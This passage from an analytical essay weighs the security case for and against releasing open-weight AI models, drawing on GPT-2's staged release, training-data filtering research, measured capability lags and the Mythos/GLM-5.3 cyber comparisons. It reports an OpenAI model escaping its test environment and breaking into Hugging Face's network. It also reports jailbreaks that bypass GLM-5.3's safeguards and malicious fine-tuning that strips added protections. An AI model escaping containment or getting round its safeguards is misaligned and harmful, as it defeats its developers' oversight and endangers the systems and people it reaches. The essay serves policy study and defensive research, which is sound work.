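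Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that norms from software might not transfer. They asked whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether attackers could use it, and whether defenders could find a remedy and spread it at a reasonable cost. A software patch often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and can reach users automatically. Locks are harder to fix. When a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility.

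Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are also hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People have good reasons to recognise one another by voice, and a software patch cannot change that habit. Software might detect artificial speech, but attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and screening telephone calls would mean surveillance and false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen security "in a significant fraction of cases", more often than it does in computer security. Their assessment excluded the wider scientific and economic benefits of publication.

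Jeff Kaufman (2023), in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, drew a similar contrast after about a year of work in biosecurity and a longer career in software. Good computer-security researchers break into systems to get them fixed and publish the details after giving the vendor perhaps 90 days. Kaufman thought this had been very good for computers but would be bad practice in biosecurity, where there is no vendor, a specific fix can take years, and a general fix may be impossible.

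The target of a misused model therefore matters. If somebody uses an open model to break into computers, nobody can fix the attacker's copy, but developers can fix the vulnerable software, and defenders can use the same model to look for flaws first. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), an essay by a company that releases open-weight models, treats the net effect on cybersecurity as uncertain for this reason. The backlog of unfixed software flaws puts defenders at a disadvantage, though it could shrink. If a model helped somebody make a pathogen, defenders could quickly fix much less.

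### Jailbreaks and research by outsiders

Supporters of open weights can reply that closed models have the same kinds of flaw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. For major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of such attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell but remained relatively high. These figures do not show that open models are equally safe, because the developer of a closed model can repair every copy at once. Attackers may find another jailbreak after the repair, but they have to start again.

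The argument from research, which LeCun also made in 2025, is stronger. Zingg and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical, acknowledge that researchers learned much of what they know about language models' vulnerabilities from work on open weights, then applied it to closed models. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the most capable of its day. On this account, outside inspection is valuable even when nobody can repair the inspected model, because what people learn can improve later ones.

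### Filtering the training data

One line of this research may help prevent misuse itself. If a model never learns something dangerous, attackers have no hidden ability to recover, and nobody needs to install a patch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

They used an open-weight Llama model to list terms typical of texts on dangerous biology. They then removed every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the total, from the bulk of the training text. For some models, they used a small classifier to recheck flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored about half of them. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% as much computing power as training. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch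 on 550 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process.

The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard set, whereas guessing among four options should score 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a stricter test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the stricter test. They lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

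O'Brien and his co-authors then fine-tuned the models on relevant scientific text to simulate an attack. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly broke those added safeguards, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

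A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, and no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such information. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can already find the information gains less from the model. Their questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what a weapon-maker would need, and their models were much weaker than leading ones.

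Evidence from larger models is mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI used some of these protective techniques in its gpt-oss models and reported that maliciously fine-tuned versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. However, Casper and colleagues cite a finding that one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. They also doubt whether filtering can separate abilities as closely related as attacking and defending computers.

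More recent work suggests that developers can strengthen data filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that pushed the model away from the unwanted knowledge, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. To bring their billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker would need over 20 times as much medical text as if the model had been trained with filtering alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes resistance to harmful fine-tuning a key goal, but warns that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards.

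This research is a benefit of openness, but most of it required open data, open code and small models, so a developer could support most of it without releasing the weights of its most dangerous model. The exception is research on behaviour that appears only in very capable models, for which outsiders need an open-weight model like R1 or special access to a closed model.

Developers must also do any filtering before release, along with any inspection whose results they want to apply to every copy. Raymond's advice to release early suits software that developers can correct the next day. Before releasing the weights of its Inkling model, Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access and ran its own fine-tuning study to see how dangerous the model could become. It released the weights after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open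 models. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3 in 2026, as Tse and colleagues describe. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access through a service, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

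## Whether withholding weights slows the spread of dangerous capabilities

According to premise 4, secrecy would not keep a capability from attackers for long. Even if that is right, a delay of a few months could matter, provided defenders use the time. OpenAI first publicly tested the premise with GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, several groups were measuring the delay directly.

### GPT-2's staged release

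In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). The 355-million-parameter version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI wanted time to study the risks at each size and for the public to become warier of what it read. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied how the models could be misused, and OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse.

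In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019), a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, estimated how much protection withholding GPT-2's weights could give. OpenAI had trained its previous model on eight graphics processors in a month. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard reasoned that 80 processors might train it in the same time. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with some trial and error. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months and welcomed the delay. But the cost would exclude small organisations without stopping a foreign government that was planning a disinformation campaign, which could easily afford it.

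By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. This supports premise 4 less than it may seem to, because most of the groups had not published their copies. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Vanya Cohen, who had worked with Gokaslan at Brown University, published a similar model that month. Withholding the weights therefore seems to have kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months, and OpenAI's decision to withhold them for a few months longer added little.

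In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that even six months of withholding the model had done more harm than good. The delay slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, in Cohen's view, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying the text they produced. OpenAI's results partly support this. It had found that detectors improved when they trained on text from larger models, and it gave better detection as a reason for releasing the full model in November. Researchers did not depend entirely on the weights, because OpenAI had published sample text from all four versions in May. But they could not vary the settings used to generate those samples, and such settings strongly affected a detector's accuracy.

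Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in The Gradient to Zhang's essay. He agreed with Zhang that someone would probably put a copy online within months, and that governments and large companies could build their own. But he argued that the delay would still give lawmakers some time to respond. OpenAI testified to Congress about synthetic media in June, though a hearing is only an early step toward a law.

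Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release of GPT-2 was not very useful in itself, because others could easily replicate the work, but might set a precedent. This modest view has the best support. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, also presented the release partly as practice, saying the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research.

The trial could not show whether a delay prevents harm, because GPT-2 turned out to be too weak to do much harm with or without one. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, but a person had picked out some of the better samples for them. OpenAI had found no misuse by August, and in November it still reported no strong evidence of any. Solaiman and her co-authors warn that they could watch only public forums and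 might have missed a government or a sophisticated criminal group. The people they did see discussing misuse had little technical understanding.

A staged release can also fail outright. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days.

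### How far behind open-weight models are in 2026

Researchers now usually estimate the capability lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's test score. Three recent estimates appear in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* from the research group Epoch AI (Lee and Barry, 2026), and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

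| Source, 2026 | What the tests measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Hacking tasks and simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Artificial Analysis's general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

The range in AISI's figure comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding or exploiting a single weakness, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also thinks it may have slightly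 underestimated the open models, since it did not try to tune its setup for them. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a longer lag of 6 to 10 months.

Raschka's figure is lower mainly because it covers general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page shows a similar difference, with an average general lag of four months in May 2026. Timing also explains part of the variation. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows until someone releases a better open model.

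The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for questions they can see, so public tests may make open models look closer than they are. Raschka also points out that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept internal.

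Premise 4 is therefore right if "long" means years. On the 2026 evidence, a leading developer that keeps its weights secret delays an open equivalent by three to ten months, depending on the skill and the test. AISI calls this "a preparation time" for defenders with access to the best closed models.

### What a delay buys

As a simplified example, suppose that defenders use a closed model to find flaws in important software and fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. After *m* months they have fixed a share of 1 − 0.9ᵐ of the original flaws. A three-month lag lets them fix 27% of the flaws before attackers get an equally capable open model, and a six-month lag lets them fix 47%.

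The result depends heavily on the rate of repair. If defenders fix only 2% of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed 11% after six months. The backlog of AI-found flaws in open-source software suggests that 10% a month may be too optimistic. The illustration also treats all flaws as equally useful to an attacker, who may need only one of the 53% that remain after six months at the 10% rate. Finally, it counts the months from when defenders get access to the model. If a developer keeps a model entirely to itself, others can't use that time to fix flaws.

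Defenders must also deliver their fixes in time. In an open-source project such as the Firefox browser, anyone can read a security fix as soon as developers publish the code, which may be some time before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Once an open model can do this, Swire's worry that a software maker cannot tell users about a security hole without also telling attackers applies even to routine updates. Shortening the time between publishing a fix and shipping it may be among the best uses of a delay in releasing weights.

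A delay can also allow time for a warning. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers a future in which open models are dangerous but closed ones are aligned, meaning that they act as people intend. If open models lagged by about six months, the closed models would have time to warn people, prepare for the danger and plan a response. For misuse by criminals, Alexander expects governments to act after a first, limited disaster, so he sees no need for safety advocates to use up their influence on a ban beforehand. He recognises that AI could advance so fast that the first disaster is already a large one, particularly in bioterrorism, where attempts are rare. Waiting for a first disaster also means accepting that some people will be harmed.

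### Claude Mythos and GLM-5.3

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to use the lag. It judged that Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, so it gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

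Some observers thought the restriction would soon be pointless. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was a little early in claiming that freely available models had closed the gap. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but ranked it well below the strongest closed American models.

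The argument was much stronger by September, because Z.AI had released GLM-5.3. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. One test asked each model to build a complete attack on a known bug in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In 100 harder tasks, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 had a success rate of 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 had scored zero. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

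The difference in safeguards was far larger than the difference in skill. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but did not work on the protected Claude models they tested. Z.AI's staged release had left little protection in the published weights. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.AI and sells closed models, but its report acknowledges that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

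Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, thought the alarm was excessive. The newsletter's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written the week Anthropic announced the model, compares the alarm with earlier scares over GPT-2 and GPT-4. Lambert guessed that running a model as large as Mythos would take about 100 high-end chips at around $10,000 a day, so only some of the people who could download it could use it. But Lambert also called the delay before open models catch up, estimated at 6 to 18 months, "a total blessing". The case for not worrying therefore rested partly on the delay that premise 4 plays down. Hardware cost now looks like a weaker barrier, since about $1,000 was enough for each of the Firefox attacks.

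In early autumn Lambert went further and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had become public in April. Lambert argued that there would have been more incidents, but that they would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends. The main evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month or so after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, known as "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by the earlier view but admits to being "nervous about it" and doubts that "fine" was the right word. Lambert observes that finding an exploit is one of several steps in an attack. For instance, an attacker with the Firefox exploit still has to get someone to visit the page.

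Lambert was right to ask for evidence of actual damage, since some predictions had been dramatic. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster". But defenders had had about five months to prepare by the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release, so that month does not show what an open Mythos would have done in April. The head start was probably worth less than the figure of 10,000 flaws suggests, because maintainers had marked few of the reported flaws as fixed. Black October is also inconclusive, because a burst of disclosures may mean that attackers have better tools, that defenders are finally finding old flaws, or both, and closed models may have found many of the flaws.

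### The break-in at Hugging Face

Supporters of open weights gained a more direct argument in July 2026, when OpenAI models with unpublished weights broke into Hugging Face's systems. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a model that found new vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and entered another company's working network. Keeping weights secret limits who can run a model, but it doesn't prevent an accident on the developer's own machines.

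Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Investigators of a break-in have to show a model the intruder's commands and malicious code. A closed service may refuse to analyse these, because its filters cannot easily distinguish an investigator from an attacker. An open-weight model avoids this problem and lets investigators keep sensitive records on their own computers. The lack of refusals also helps criminals. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks set by the safety organisation SaferAI.

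The incident supports giving defenders access to capable models, which is a different claim from Linus's law. Hugging Face benefited from having a useful tool that no supplier could withhold in an emergency. Closed developers could partly meet this need by approving defenders in advance and relaxing the filters for them, as Anthropic did for its partners in Project Glasswing. But a small organisation might not be approved, and few victims know beforehand that they will need help.

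GLM-5.2 was also several months behind the best closed models when Hugging Face used it, so the case supports having good open models available more than publishing the weights of the most capable model.

### Marginal risk as a common test

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what was already possible. An assessor first specifies the threat, then estimates the existing risk and the strength of existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that the open model adds to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the addition, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to published research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found the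 evidence insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

Supporters of open weights can use the test to defend releasing a model that adds little to what is already available. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 partly because readers found its text only slightly more credible than that of the version already public (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72). The same argument applies to Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December 2026. Ergo scored 323 on the index that Raschka used, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had already been available for four weeks, scored 337. Unless Ergo is unusually good at something dangerous that the index does not measure, withholding it would have kept very little from attackers.

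Opponents can apply the same test to GLM-5.3 and get a different answer. Its predecessor could not do the harder hijacking tasks, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, and the closed Claude models that Anthropic tested had safeguards that resisted simple attacks. Comparing only the models' capabilities would miss the difference in safeguards. A criminal may gain a lot from an open model that is no more capable than a closed one if the closed model refuses to help or its developer can suspend the criminal's account. A full assessment must also count the benefits to defenders, such as those Hugging Face got from GLM-5.2.

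The test can mislead if each developer compares its model only with the latest open release. Suppose ten successive releases each add 5% to the harm attackers can do. Each increase looks minor, but together they add 63%. Also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools that were public a year earlier, would show the accumulated increase.
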